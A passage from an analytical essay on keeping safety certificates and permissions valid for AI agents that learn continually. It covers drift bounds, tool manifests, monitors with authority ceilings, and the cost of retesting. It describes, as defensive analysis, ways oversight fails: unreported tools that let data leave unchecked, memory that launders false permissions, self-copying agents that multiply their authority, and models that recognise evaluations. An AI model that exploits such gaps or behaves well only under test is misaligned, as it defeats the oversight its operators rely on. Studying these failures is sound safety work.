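The errors in these measurements accumulate too. Ten findings, each at 95% confidence, could have up to a 50% chance of including a mistake. Usama and Qadir control this by giving the *t*-th update an error allowance of 6α/(π²*t*²), so the total never exceeds α however many updates follow. With a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. They also prove a limit on accumulated change outside all the declared areas, which adds together the change allowed in each update. For some specially trained updates, they certified that at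 most 5% of decisions there would change. If every update may change 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, or just over four days at Composer's pace.

Some certificates already include a term for drift. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) builds one into a certificate for control systems. If a check that the calculation depends on fails, the bound goes to 1 and the certificate can't be used to justify deployment. This is the right default for a learning agent as well. A company that can't bound *d* should assume it is 1 rather than leave it out of the sum.

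### Tying a certificate to the agent

If a company can't measure the shift after every update, it needs a simpler way to tell whether a certificate still applies to the agent it is running. It could record an identifier at certification and compare it later, but every candidate identifier will flag some agents the certificate still applies to and miss some it no longer does.

| Identifier | Harmless changes it rejects | Harmful changes it misses |
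|---|---|---|
| Hash of the full state | A corrected typo; any new memory | New code on a remote tool's server |
| Tool manifest | A bug fix in a tool | Bad memories, instructions or weights |
| Model version | A new release that behaves the same | Changes to the harness; retraining under the old name |
| Behavioural profile | New wording for the same actions | Rare behaviour outside the sample; good behaviour only under test |

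A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and altering a single byte produces a different one. The company could hash the agent's weights, memory, tool files and workflow together. A matching hash would show that none of these stored parts had changed since the evaluation. But an agent that saves a note after each task would lose its certificate after its first task. Zhang and Zhang object to exact hashes for this reason, and for a learning agent the objection is decisive if a mismatch automatically ends the grant. Comparing hashes is still an easy way to detect that something has changed.

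Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, hashes only the tool manifest, a list of each tool's name, version, permissions and code hash. The issuer puts a hash of the manifest in the agent's certificate. Whenever the agent requests access, a verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses access if the two differ. Suppose an agent certified for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Ordinary login credentials would still work, but under this scheme the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises it again. In a test with five agents, the check caught both an added tool and a tool with altered code.

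Zhou deliberately leaves memories and user preferences out of the manifest, reasoning that tools determine which actions are possible and seldom change, while context determines which actions the agent chooses and changes constantly. Tracking tools is a sensible way to control what an agent can reach. But a matching manifest can't establish that a behavioural certificate is still valid, because memories like those in Zhao and colleagues' experiment can change the agent's choices without changing the hash.

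The manifest has gaps even as a record of what an agent can reach. If a tool's code is secret, Zhou can hash only its public description, which misses a silent change on the operator's server. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can also extend its reach through an unchanged tool, because a call may create a new account or credential. For example, the coding agent could use its terminal to generate an access token, and its manifest would stay the same.

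Under this scheme, each tool update voids the certificate, so frequent updates are a nuisance. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions at once and using short-lived certificates that renew automatically. He estimates that an agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year, each taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second. That time covers signing a certificate but not deciding whether the changed tool deserves one. Approving a range of versions in advance skips that decision.

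Zhou's certificates also allow a simpler check, because they record the model's provider, name and version. In one test, this check caught an agent that was running Claude Haiku 4.5 when its certificate specified Claude Sonnet 4. But the check depends on how the developer labels its models. If every Composer checkpoint had its own number, a certificate would lapse every five hours, while if all checkpoints shared one name, it would stay valid through all 33 updates in a week. And if each customer's copy learned separately, a single version number could cover many different agents.

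A behavioural profile avoids these problems by recording what the agent does. Zhou runs the declared model again on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If a fraction ε of inputs would now produce a mismatch, the chance that *n* random inputs all match is (1 − ε)^*n*. Setting this equal to α, the accepted chance of error, gives

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*).

If 50 outputs match, we can be 99% confident that at most 8.9% of inputs would produce a mismatch. With 500 matching outputs, this limit falls to 0.9%, and with about 4,600 it falls to 0.1%. A profile is therefore practical as a rough check, but one precise enough to support the coding agent's certificate would be as large as the original test.

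It also depends on what counts as a match. Zhou compared nine models' answers to repeated prompts, character by character, with deliberate randomness switched off. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched one another almost perfectly, averaging 0.987 out of 1. Kimi K2.5's averaged only 0.169, close to the 0.114 average between different models, so a profile of its wording would identify it poorly.

The method caught small models that Zhou had trained to have hidden backdoors at least 90% of the time in every configuration. But the altered models' answers had a match score of only 0.057 with the originals' answers, which suggests that training had changed their wording everywhere. If so, the method would probably flag harmless training too. Comparing actions instead of wording would suit a learning agent better, though it would still miss a rare action that the sample didn't trigger.

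The choice of identifier should depend on what the certificate claims. If it claims that the agent has no tool that can reach the deployment server, a manifest covers most of what the claim depends on. The coding agent's certificate claims a rate of harmful actions, which depends on everything that influences the agent's choices. The company can use a hash to detect a change, but it needs new evidence about the agent's behaviour to learn whether the change affects that rate.

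### When the agent stays the same

A certificate can also stop applying even when every hash, manifest and version still matches. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent evaluated under certain assumptions about market volatility and how easily the agent can find buyers. After a severe disruption, the same agent with the same strategy is trading in conditions the evaluation didn't cover.

Similarly, if a colleague stored a customer database password in the coding agent's repository, the agent's habit of copying configuration files into test reports, harmless during the trials, would leak it. Even the next stage of an ordinary job can matter. Zhang and Zhang note that an agent that moves from testing code to pushing it begins to affect a remote system, although the agent and its tools are exactly the same. If the evaluators tested the agent mostly on local work, their result is weak evidence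 about how it behaves when pushing code.

The agent and its environment produce trajectories together, so *d* can grow when only the environment changes. For a change in the mix of tasks, a tighter limit than ε + *d* applies. Usama and Qadir show that if no kind of input has become more than *w* times as common, the rate of unwanted changes can grow by at most a factor of *w*. The same bound applies to the rate of harmful actions, provided that the agent behaves as before on each kind of task.

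Suppose database migrations, which move a company's records into a new structure, made up 5% of the trials and now make up 20% of the agent's work, while the proportions among the other tasks stay the same. Then *w* is 4, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The cruder formula gives a *d* of 15 percentage points and a limit of 15.1%. If the trials included no migrations, *w* is infinite and the tighter formula gives no limit.

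## Which changes should end a permission

When a certificate no longer describes an agent, the issuer of the grant has to decide whether the permission still stands. An agent that learns can't work if every change ends its permission, but a grant offers little protection if it survives them all. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) mentions requiring fresh authorisation only after a significant change in what the agent can do. This middle course requires someone to decide which changes are significant.

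Zhang and Zhang give a way of doing this. They split the decision into three questions:

- Did the agent or its task change in a way that matters to this grant?
- If the grant still stands, what authority should be active now?
- What authority can no evidence ever exceed?

Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* had already extended access control to cover changing attributes and checks made while a permission is in use. Zhang and Zhang add a separate reason for ending a permission: its holder or the holder's setting may no longer match what the user approved, even if every action stays within bounds.

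### The envelope and the ceiling

In this model, a monitoring program that the agent cannot modify checks each protected action, meaning any action whose effects the grant governs, such as writing a file or sending data. The monitor also labels every relevant change, for example as "skill loaded", "tool added" or "entered deployment".

Zhang and Zhang call the grant's list of permitted changes the transition envelope. The grant stays in force as long as every label since it began is on the list. If any label is missing, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action.

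While the grant is in force, the software running the agent proposes how much authority should be active. The monitor keeps only the part of the proposal that lies inside the authority ceiling *B*:

*P*ₜ = proposalₜ ∩ *B*.

If the software proposes editing, testing and deploying for the coding agent, the monitor activates only editing and testing, because deployment lies outside *B*. A proposal that only removes authority always succeeds. A proposal that adds any authority, even if it removes some other kind, must also meet an evidence condition that the issuer wrote into the grant.

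Cloud services already use the same intersection. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an account's effective permissions are those in both its own policy and a separate boundary.

The envelope and the ceiling are independent tests, and an agent can fail one while passing the other. Suppose the company replaces the coding agent's model with another provider's but leaves its tools and permissions unchanged. The agent's possible effects stay the same, so it passes the ceiling test. But the user never approved an agent built on this model, and if the envelope excludes a change of provider, the monitor suspends the grant. In another case, the envelope might allow the agent to learn new routines, and it might learn one that ends in a deployment. The monitor then blocks the deployment because it exceeds the ceiling, but the grant stays in force.

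The two failures also require different responses. The monitor can trim an excessive proposal on its own, but a person must intervene when a grant is suspended.

### Why the ceiling stays fixed

The permissions an agent needs for a job can change as it learns. An agent that starts using a test routine that works over a network needs permission to send data, but it no longer needs that permission once it replaces the online check with a local one. A new method may also require a different permission from the old one, such as permission to call an outside service instead of permission to read a local password. A fixed set of permissions is therefore likely to be too small to finish the job or too large for most of it.

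Zhang and Zhang argue against basing an agent's authority only on what it needs, because that need depends on the agent's own state and plans. An attacker who plants an instruction in the agent's memory changes its plan, and therefore what it appears to need, so the system would grant authority because the attacker asked for it.

Good performance can't safely raise the ceiling either, because the agent may be able to produce the evidence itself. If test results could raise the ceiling step by step, the real ceiling would be the highest level the agent could reach through its own conduct, however low the current one is. With a fixed ceiling, forged evidence can at most activate all of *B*, which the issuer had already accepted as possible.

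This argument is convincing, but it means the company has to choose *B* carefully. The company should include pushing to development branches in *B* only if it could tolerate the agent pushing at the worst possible moment, because an attacker may be able to get around any smaller set of active permissions.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Zhang and Zhang prove that, under four assumptions, no change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings the user issued. They call this non-amplification. The assumptions are that the monitor checks every protected effect, that the request it checks covers everything the action will do, that all active and delegated authority lies within a ceiling issued by the user, and that the agent cannot control the monitor.

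Write Req(*a*) for the effects that the monitor takes action *a* to request, and Eff(*Sₜ*, *a*) for the effects it really has when the agent and its surroundings are in state *Sₜ*. For any action that the monitor admits,

Eff(*Sₜ*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*.

The first step is the assumption that requests cover real effects. The second holds because the monitor admits only requests within the active authority, and the third holds because the active authority never exceeds the ceiling. The chain applies to every protected effect because all of them pass through the monitor.

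The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. It doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the result holds as well after 33 updates as after one. It doesn't use the transition envelope either, so suspending a grant after an unapproved change adds nothing to this guarantee. Suspension needs a different justification, which is that the user approved a particular kind of agent.

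**Complete mediation** means that the monitor must cover every route to a protected effect. If it checks the coding agent's tool calls but a test script can open its own network connection, the script can send data unchecked. Even mature systems have exceptions that an administrator could overlook. In AWS, a policy attached to a resource can give a user in the same account access that the user's permissions boundary does not list. To prevent this, an administrator must explicitly deny the access.

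**Sound bounds on effects.** Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which their guarantee fails without this assumption. An agent is allowed to edit source files and run tests but has no network tool. Its harness then loads one without notifying the monitor. The agent asks to run a test that sends its output to the new tool's server. The monitor applies its rule correctly but has no record of the new tool, so it admits the request as a permitted test run. The data leaves the machine, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

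The monitor's information about the agent can be incomplete, but it must never underestimate what the agent can do. If the agent has a terminal, the monitor can't work this out exactly, because that would require predicting what arbitrary programs do. It therefore has to overestimate, and will sometimes stop harmless work. The coding agent runs tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and a test can execute almost any code. A safe estimate of what the agent can do therefore has to include everything the sandbox allows, and the company can make that estimate narrow enough to be useful only by restricting the sandbox.

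**Limited delegation.** A subagent may receive only authority that its parent holds and its subtask requires. If the coding agent uses a subagent to correct the documentation, the subagent should be able to edit those files but not push the changes. A single grant must also cover the whole of each action. Otherwise the agent could combine two narrow grants to do something that neither allows.

When an agent creates copies of itself, applying the envelope test to each one separately can miss an increase in their combined authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. Each successor passes the test and inherits the grant, so together they can spend 200, though every payment is of a permitted kind. Zhang and Zhang say they have not solved authority across whole populations of agents.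 Zhu and Wang propose dividing the original allowance among the successors. Their program made the intended decision in all 32 test cases through each of two interfaces, which shows that it follows its own rules but doesn't test Zhang and Zhang's model.

**The monitor has to be outside the agent's control.** If the coding agent could edit its approval policy, the other assumptions would be worthless. It also must not be able to edit the record of what it may do. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studied agents that relied on their own memory of changing permissions. The memory came to contain a false permission for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and agents then acted on it in 99.0% of matched trials. Correcting the record almost eliminated the unauthorised actions. The errors arose without an attacker, partly because the agents mistook restatements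 of a permission for changes to it.

### Harm inside the ceiling

The theorem limits the kinds of effect an agent can have, but it doesn't show that the agent is acceptable or that its actions serve the user. The coding agent's ceiling allows it to edit every source file in the repository, so it also allows the agent to ruin them all. After 33 updates the agent still can't deploy, but the ceiling doesn't limit its rate of harmful edits. The ceiling therefore can't replace the certificate, which did limit that rate.

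The theorem also doesn't prevent permitted actions from adding up to a leak. The coding agent may read a password in one file and then push a test report containing it to a development branch. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a limit on combinations for this reason. One of its rules forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends information out or changes something outside. The rule also counts past access, because sensitive data an agent has read may still be in its context after it gives up access.

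Zhang and Zhang's *B* can't express such a rule by itself, because it lists permitted effects and allows any combination of them. Adding Parkinson and colleagues' ceiling would therefore be useful, although they haven't tested it either.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that a monitor should watch for into six classes.

| Class | Examples | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
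| Control state | New model, instructions, skills or lasting memory | Re-examine the agent; continue only if the envelope allows the change |
| Capability | New tool, credential or network access; altered tool code | Recalculate its possible effects; reduce authority or request a narrow new grant |
| Delegation | New subagent; new model or prompt for an existing one | Limit the subagent to what its subtask needs |
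| Task or phase | From testing to committing; from drafting to sending | Tie authority to the phase, with a check before the next one |
| Trust context | A webpage, email or tool output becomes lasting input | Record where it came from; restrict what the agent saves; review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Changed approval rules, sandbox, logging or rollback | Block further action; allow such changes only by a route outside the agent's control |

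The classes overlap, and a change in one of them doesn't automatically end the grant. The issuer uses the classes to identify what to reconsider, then uses the envelope to determine whether the grant continues. Only changes to enforcement always require a stop, because they can remove the protection that made the grant safe to issue.

Suppose the coding agent installs an outside software package whose error message includes advice to switch off a security check whenever a test fails. The agent saves this advice as a standing rule, which changes both its control state and its trust context. If the envelope allows all memory updates, the grant stays in force and the agent applies the rule to future work, but if the envelope allows none, the agent has to stop after saving its first note.

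The company could instead allow notes based on its own repository and suspend the grant when the agent saves a rule from an outside source. This would catch the bad advice if the harness records where each rule came from. It wouldn't catch everything, because even memories of ordinary, harmless work made the agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments less safe.

Next, the agent gains a tool that sends test reports to an outside service. This is a change in capability, and the effects in *B* don't include sending data there. If the envelope allows new tools, the agent keeps working and the monitor blocks each attempt to send a report. A developer who wants the reports can then request a grant for that one service. If the envelope excludes new tools, the monitor suspends the grant even if the agent never uses the tool. The more permissive envelope is less disruptive, but it is safe only if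 the monitor observes all network traffic.

Finally, the agent finishes testing and is ready to release its work. The agent and its tools are unchanged, so the monitor can detect the change only from the phase label. The company could keep the permission to push to development branches inactive until the tests pass on a server the agent can't alter. Deployment still needs a new grant, even if the tests pass.

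This approach works less well for weight updates that happen every five hours. If "routine weight update" is on the list of allowed changes, the grant survives the 33rd update as easily as the first, because the monitor checks the kind of change but not how much change has built up. If it isn't on the list, the agent has to stop every five hours.

Zhang and Zhang describe a similar problem, compositional drift, which they consider the main one their model leaves open. For example, the envelope might permit an agent to add a software package and to edit a configuration file, but the two changes together might open a route to the network. They suggest recalculating the agent's possible effects before each action. This would reveal the new route, but not whether the agent had gradually become more careless with effects it was already allowed to have. The company could also count weight updates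 itself, by giving every tenth one a special label and leaving that label off the list. The grant would then lapse after 50 hours and stay lapsed until somebody tested the agent again.

### Choosing the ceiling

The theorem's guarantee depends on the ceiling *B*, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing it. If *B* is too high, the guarantee means little, and if it is too low, the agent keeps stopping to ask for a new grant.

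People tend to set limits too high. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. In their own example, an assistant that summarises the open issues in one repository needs two read-only tools. A common kind of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, for every repository its user can reach.

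Asking the user more often is a weak remedy. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. They propose giving an agent little authority at first. Each addition would use up part of a limited budget, and a larger part as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. An agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so the system issuing the permissions would have to enforce the limit.

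### What an experiment would measure

To test their model, Zhang and Zhang propose running the same tasks before and after controlled changes to an agent, and measuring four things:

- **Grant persistence rate:** how often the old grant is still in force after a change.
- **Unauthorised-effect rate:** how often an action after a change has an effect outside the originally permitted set.
- **False invalidation rate:** how often a harmless change suspends the grant.
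- **Interaction cost:** how often the user has to authorise the agent again.

A company would need all four, because a bad policy can do well on some of them. A permission that nothing can end causes no false suspensions and never interrupts the user. Asking before every action reduces the chance of an unauthorised effect but requires the most interaction from the user. Zhang and Zhang also advise experimenters to define the permitted goals and phases in advance, so that the results don't depend on how a language model interprets what the user wanted.

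As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* discusses the problem and also says that evaluators should separately measure whether a grant survives and whether effects stay within bounds. Shajari also keeps authority below a limit set by the issuer, but tests a different system on simulated trading.

The closest measurement is in *When Consent Outlives Context*, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined eight coding agents in real use and found that in several of them a user's approval outlasts the task or session in which the user gave it. The researchers then calculated the share of later actions normally requiring approval that could go ahead without it because of approvals given during earlier harmless tasks. For Goose, which remembers approvals by tool name, the share was 100% after one task. After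 64 tasks, it was 84% for Gemini CLI, 12% for Codex and 11% for OpenCode.

These figures show that some products let old approvals cover a great deal of new work, and that how much they cover depends heavily on how the product stores them. But the researchers varied the agents' past tasks and did not update the agents themselves, so the figures don't show how often an approval stays in force after the agent changes in a way that should have ended it.

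## Repeating the evaluation on a schedule or after a trigger

When a change casts doubt on an agent's certificate, the most direct remedy is to test the agent again. The issuer has to decide in advance whether a date, a number of updates or an event will trigger the next test, and each of these triggers misses some changes.

### Dates, counts and events

A date is the easiest trigger to enforce, because a certificate with an expiry date lapses even if nobody acts. It also leads to a new test after unrecorded changes, such as a slow shift in the kind of work the agent receives. But a fixed date doesn't adjust to how fast the agent learns. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for connecting test evidence to deployment decisions, suggests that an authorisation in the most closely watched category should last at most 90 days. The hypothetical coding agent would go through 432 updates in that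 time.

If a company retests an agent after every tenth update, testing keeps pace with the agent's learning, and the agent is never more than ten versions away from one that was tested. But a corrected typo and a retrained model each count as one update, and if the agent learns by storing memories, it is unclear whether to count each note or each session. Changes in the agent's surroundings also don't add to the count. An agent that has stopped learning could move from testing code to migrating databases without triggering a retest, although its certificate may no longer apply.

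Retesting after an event focuses effort where something is known to have changed. Srivastava's list of events includes a change to a recorded component, an incident or near miss, and an expansion of the agent's authority. This approach fails when nobody notices the event, for example when the operator of a remote tool alters its program. It also fails when no single change is large enough to trigger a retest. Srivastava's rules don't model how small changes add up, so each organisation has to set its own limit on the total.

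R-BED combines these triggers by having someone review the evidence when its period ends or when a component it depends on changes, whichever comes first. For an agent that learns, the company should also require a review after a set number of updates, because a long run of small updates can fail to set off the other two triggers.

### What the proposed schemes would require

Srivastava's method is one of four recent proposals for renewing or withdrawing an agent's permission. Nobody appears to have tried any of them in practice.

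Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose an "autonomy certificate" that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Their five levels range from agents that the user operates directly to agents that the user can only watch and switch off. A developer would submit a working agent and an argument, backed by evidence, that it will not exceed the stated level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would then run private tests. The developer would have to repeat this process if the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment changed. Feng and colleagues allow a faster route if the updates are minor and the approval of an earlier version makes the new one easy to review.

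A learning agent would use the faster route almost every time, so the definition of a minor update matters a great deal, and Feng and colleagues leave it open. A developer could submit 33 small updates in a row and have reviewers compare each with the previous version. By the end, the agent might be very different from the version that the outside body tested in full. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one.

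*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) adds an expiry date and a way to withdraw permission early. An authority would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and approve it only if every score reached a threshold set for that country and field. Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm, so that scale would have to be reversed to avoid favouring dangerous systems. Approval could come with conditions, including more frequent reassessment, which would suit an agent that learns. The authority could suspend or revoke approval after a serious incident, if the evidence proved wrong, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if regulators raised the thresholds.

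Saparning claims a system that drifts out of compliance would automatically lose its permission. But a certificate can only reflect what has been measured, so somebody would still have to repeat the tests often enough to notice the drift.

A party that can suspend an agent may do so for reasons other than safety. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers agents that act inside a user's account on a platform such as an online shop. A platform with its own assistant could cite safety to shut out a rival's. Under the paper's proposed scheme, Certified Delegation, the platform would have to admit any agent that meets a published standard, and could suspend one only on documented grounds, such as unauthorised access to data. Emergency suspensions would have a time limit. If the fault is disputed or fixable, the agent's provider would receive notice, a chance to fix the fault, an appeal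 and a route to recertification.

The standard would also change, through periodic reviews and after events such as the discovery of a new vulnerability, so an agent could fall out of compliance without changing. For a learning agent, the fix will often be another update. Recertification should then test the updated agent as a new version, instead of only confirming that the reported fault is gone.

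The evidence for these schemes is thin. Zhang and Xu simulated theirs, and it outperformed both full platform control and full user control in 13 of 14 sets of assumptions. However, they chose the values to illustrate their argument, and the simulations concern incentives to invest, not renewals. Saparning offers a rollout plan that starts with insurers and critical infrastructure in 2026–2027. Srivastava published R-BED only in November 2026 and says nobody has validated it empirically. One of its seven untested hypotheses is that teams can complete the records at an acceptable cost.

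### What full retesting would cost

The size of each test follows from Zhou's formula for matching outputs, with harmful actions in place of mismatches. If *n* trials all go well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Srivastava gives the exact counts as 29 clean trials for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work.

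The coding agent is updated every five hours, or 1,752 times a year. Testing all of those versions to the 0.1% standard would take about 5.3 million trials. Five hours is the fastest pace Cursor gives, so this total is an upper limit for an agent like Composer. The table shows how the total falls if the company tests less often or accepts a looser bound.

| Test after | Updates between tests | Trials a year for a 0.1% bound | Trials a year for a 1% bound |
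|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 1 | 5.3 million | 530,000 |
| Every tenth update | 10 | 530,000 | 53,000 |
| Every week | about 33 | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Every 90 days | 432 | 12,000 | 1,200 |

Each bound applies only to the version that the evaluators tested, so the cheaper rows leave more versions without evidence of their own.

Testing also takes time. If each trial takes five minutes, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, and the company must keep 50 copies of the agent running around the clock to finish each test before the next update arrives. It would run 14,400 trials a day, perhaps to support 300 real tasks. A developer that serves thousands of customers from the same weights could spread this cost much more easily than a company with its own agent.

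A test that tolerates no failures also rejects many good agents. An agent that takes a harmful action in 0.01% of trials on average, a tenth of the certificate's limit, would still fail a 3,000-trial test about 26% of the time. Evaluators could allow one harmful action, but they would then need about 4,700 trials for the same bound. Frequent testing also gives unsafe versions more chances to pass by luck, and approval tests for updates have to control this error.

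### Testing only the affected claims

Another way to save effort is to repeat only the tests that a change could have affected. R-BED does this with an Evidence Validity Register. Each record in it links a claim to the test behind it, the configuration tested, an owner and a date for review. It also lists the components on which the evidence depends and how important each one is. When a component changes, the importance of the dependency and the size of the change determine what happens to the evidence:

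| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a deadline, but not wider authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved.

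Srivastava applies this to an invented customer-service agent with four records of evidence. A small edit to the agent's prompt leaves all four intact. A major model change invalidates the record about refunds above the limit, requires a second to be retested and a third to be reviewed, and does not affect the fourth.

The coding agent's company would avoid the most re-evaluation on claims that a program outside the agent enforces. The claim that the agent can't deploy code depends on its credentials and the deployment server's rules, so the evidence for it remains valid after 33 weight updates. The harmful-action rate, however, depends critically on the weights. If the company classes each update as a patch, a person has to review the evidence every five hours, and if it classes each one as a minor change, it has to run 3,000 trials. To choose between these labels, the company needs to know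 how much the update changed the agent's behaviour, which the trials were meant to measure.

Selective testing also misses unexpected side effects. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) collects examples from ordinary training. When OpenAI rewarded a model for a "nerdy" conversational style, the model began to mention goblins more often. In other research, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave much more widely. An engineer listing the components behind a safety claim would be unlikely to include either kind of training. Usama and Qadir's measurements also suggest that such effects are common, since most of the decisions their updates changed were outside the area the update was meant to affect.

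The company could therefore test all the affected claims and a random sample of the rest. If 300 trials across the areas thought to be unaffected produced no failures, it could bound the failure rate there below 1%. A sample of that size would reveal a large side effect but not a small one. R-BED reserves part of its monitoring budget for audits chosen at random rather than by priority, so that pathways thought to be safe are also checked.

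### When each user's agent learns separately

All these figures assume that everyone uses the same agent. Suppose instead that the company gives each of its 200 programmers a separate instance, which builds up its own memory. A full test of every instance would take 600,000 trials per round. The company could instead run 3,000 trials in total, 15 for each instance, and if none showed harm, the average rate of harm would still be bounded below 0.1%. But 15 clean trials show only that a particular instance does harm in fewer than about 18% of its tasks, so one programmer's agent could be dangerous even if the average rate were very low.

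Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how such instances develop instead of testing only the version at release. In their formal description, an agent's output *y* to a request *x* follows a probability distribution *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the agent's internal state, including its weights, stored memories and the current conversation. A frozen model begins every session in the same state, so a test of one copy applies to all copies. If each instance's state changes with its own experience, two users can make the same request and get different behaviour.

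An agent's full state is too large to compare directly, so evaluators would summarise it as a behavioural profile. The profile covers what the agent can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities), such as how often it refuses. It leaves out individual facts and permissions, which the company would have to track separately because a memorised password or a new tool could make an instance dangerous without changing its profile.

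Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a sandbox in which evaluators run many copies of an agent through long series of sessions before release. They could write the inputs themselves, use simulated users who react to the agent's answers, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause a copy's learning, run ordinary tests on it and record its profile. The results would show how often normal use leads to bad behaviour and how hard an attacker would have to work to cause it, for instance by asking a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken the agent's refusals.

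The same records could train a program to forecast how an instance will develop. Each training example would pair a copy's state and the interactions that followed with the profile evaluators measured afterwards. The program would use a deployed instance's state and likely inputs to predict the instance's later profile, with a margin of uncertainty. It should also flag an instance that becomes hard to predict or whose inputs look like an attack.

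Pacchiardi and colleagues argue for this approach but did not build the sandbox or the forecasting program. For part of it, they cite one precedent, in which Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within its context. That kind of learning disappears when the session ends. Even a moderately accurate forecast of lasting changes would let the company test the most worrying of its 200 instances first. But the forecast would be a weak basis for a certificate, because it would use the histories of other instances to infer that one instance is safe.

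The forecasts may also be impossible to make far ahead. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small difference δ between two starting states grows roughly as δ*e*^(λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ measures how fast the states separate. If the forecast stops being useful once the difference reaches Δ, it lasts for a time of

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurement extends the forecast only a little, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. If differences between instances doubled every ten updates, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by 33 updates, or one week for the coding agent.

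Learning may also settle into any of several stable patterns, called attractors. For example, an agent's existing memories influence what it retrieves, so they can reinforce themselves. If every copy in the sandbox settles into good behaviour, the agent may be reliable, or the evaluators may never have produced the rare history that leads to bad behaviour. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, with whole histories as the trials. Even 3,000 clean histories, each covering weeks of simulated use, would be compatible with 1,000 bad instances among a million users. They would also give no protection against an attacker, who chooses a history deliberately.

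Nobody knows how serious these obstacles are for real agents. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one pair of diverging copies can show that chaos exists, but good results in a sandbox can't rule it out elsewhere. They recommend starting experiments on today's memory systems and designing agents that learn more predictably or that pause learning when predictions become unreliable.

### When an agent learns from its tests

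Repeated evaluation is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, but each test gives a learning agent another chance to notice how the two differ.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose during an experimental training run. This doesn't show how quickly an agent would develop such awareness through ordinary use, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would. But evaluators can't assume that an agent that was unaware of its first test will be unaware of later ones.

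Pacchiardi and colleagues raise the same concern about their sandbox, where an agent that recognised the evaluation might explore differently. This would mislead the evaluators about how learning changes the agent, and any program trained on the results would predict its behaviour under test rather than in deployment.

The company can prevent the working agent from learning from a test by testing a copy and deleting it afterwards, although the agent may still have learned elsewhere to recognise tests. The copy also needs to be able to do what the agent normally does, because any difference could reveal the test. If the coding agent usually saves notes, for example, the copy should save them to a temporary store. If the developer always releases the version with the best test score, successive versions can still become adapted to the tests, even though no version has learned from taking them.

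Evaluators can also keep tests secret, as the outside body would in Feng and colleagues' scheme. An agent can't memorise answers to questions it has never seen, but it may recognise the evaluators' style. Secrecy also takes a lot of work at this pace, because evaluators would have to write more than five million tasks a year to have new ones for every update.

Evidence from real use avoids the problem of recognition because the agent is doing real work. Cursor makes a related point about training, that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. But real use produces evidence slowly. If the coding agent does 300 tasks a day and a reviewer checks them all, 3,000 tasks take ten days, during which the agent receives 48 updates. A clean result then describes the average of 48 versions and may not hold for the latest. The reviewer also finds any harm only after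 it has happened.

The company could instead replay recorded tasks on a copy of the current version. This makes the tests more realistic and keeps any damage inside the sandbox, but a recording can't show how the user would have replied to anything the current version does differently.

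## Detecting drift while the agent is running

Between scheduled tests, the coding agent's logs record what users asked for, what the agent did and how the work turned out. A drift detector is a program that reads these logs as they grow and raises an alarm when the agent or its work departs too far from what evaluators saw at certification. Its main use is to bring the next test forward. A lack of alarms isn't a reason to renew the certificate, since the detector may not have enough evidence yet.

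### Inputs, behaviour and outcomes

Drift in a language-model system can begin in the prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback or refusal policy (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). A company often can't see where a change began, but it can sort its signals by where the change shows up.

| Drift in | Signals for the coding agent | Main weakness |
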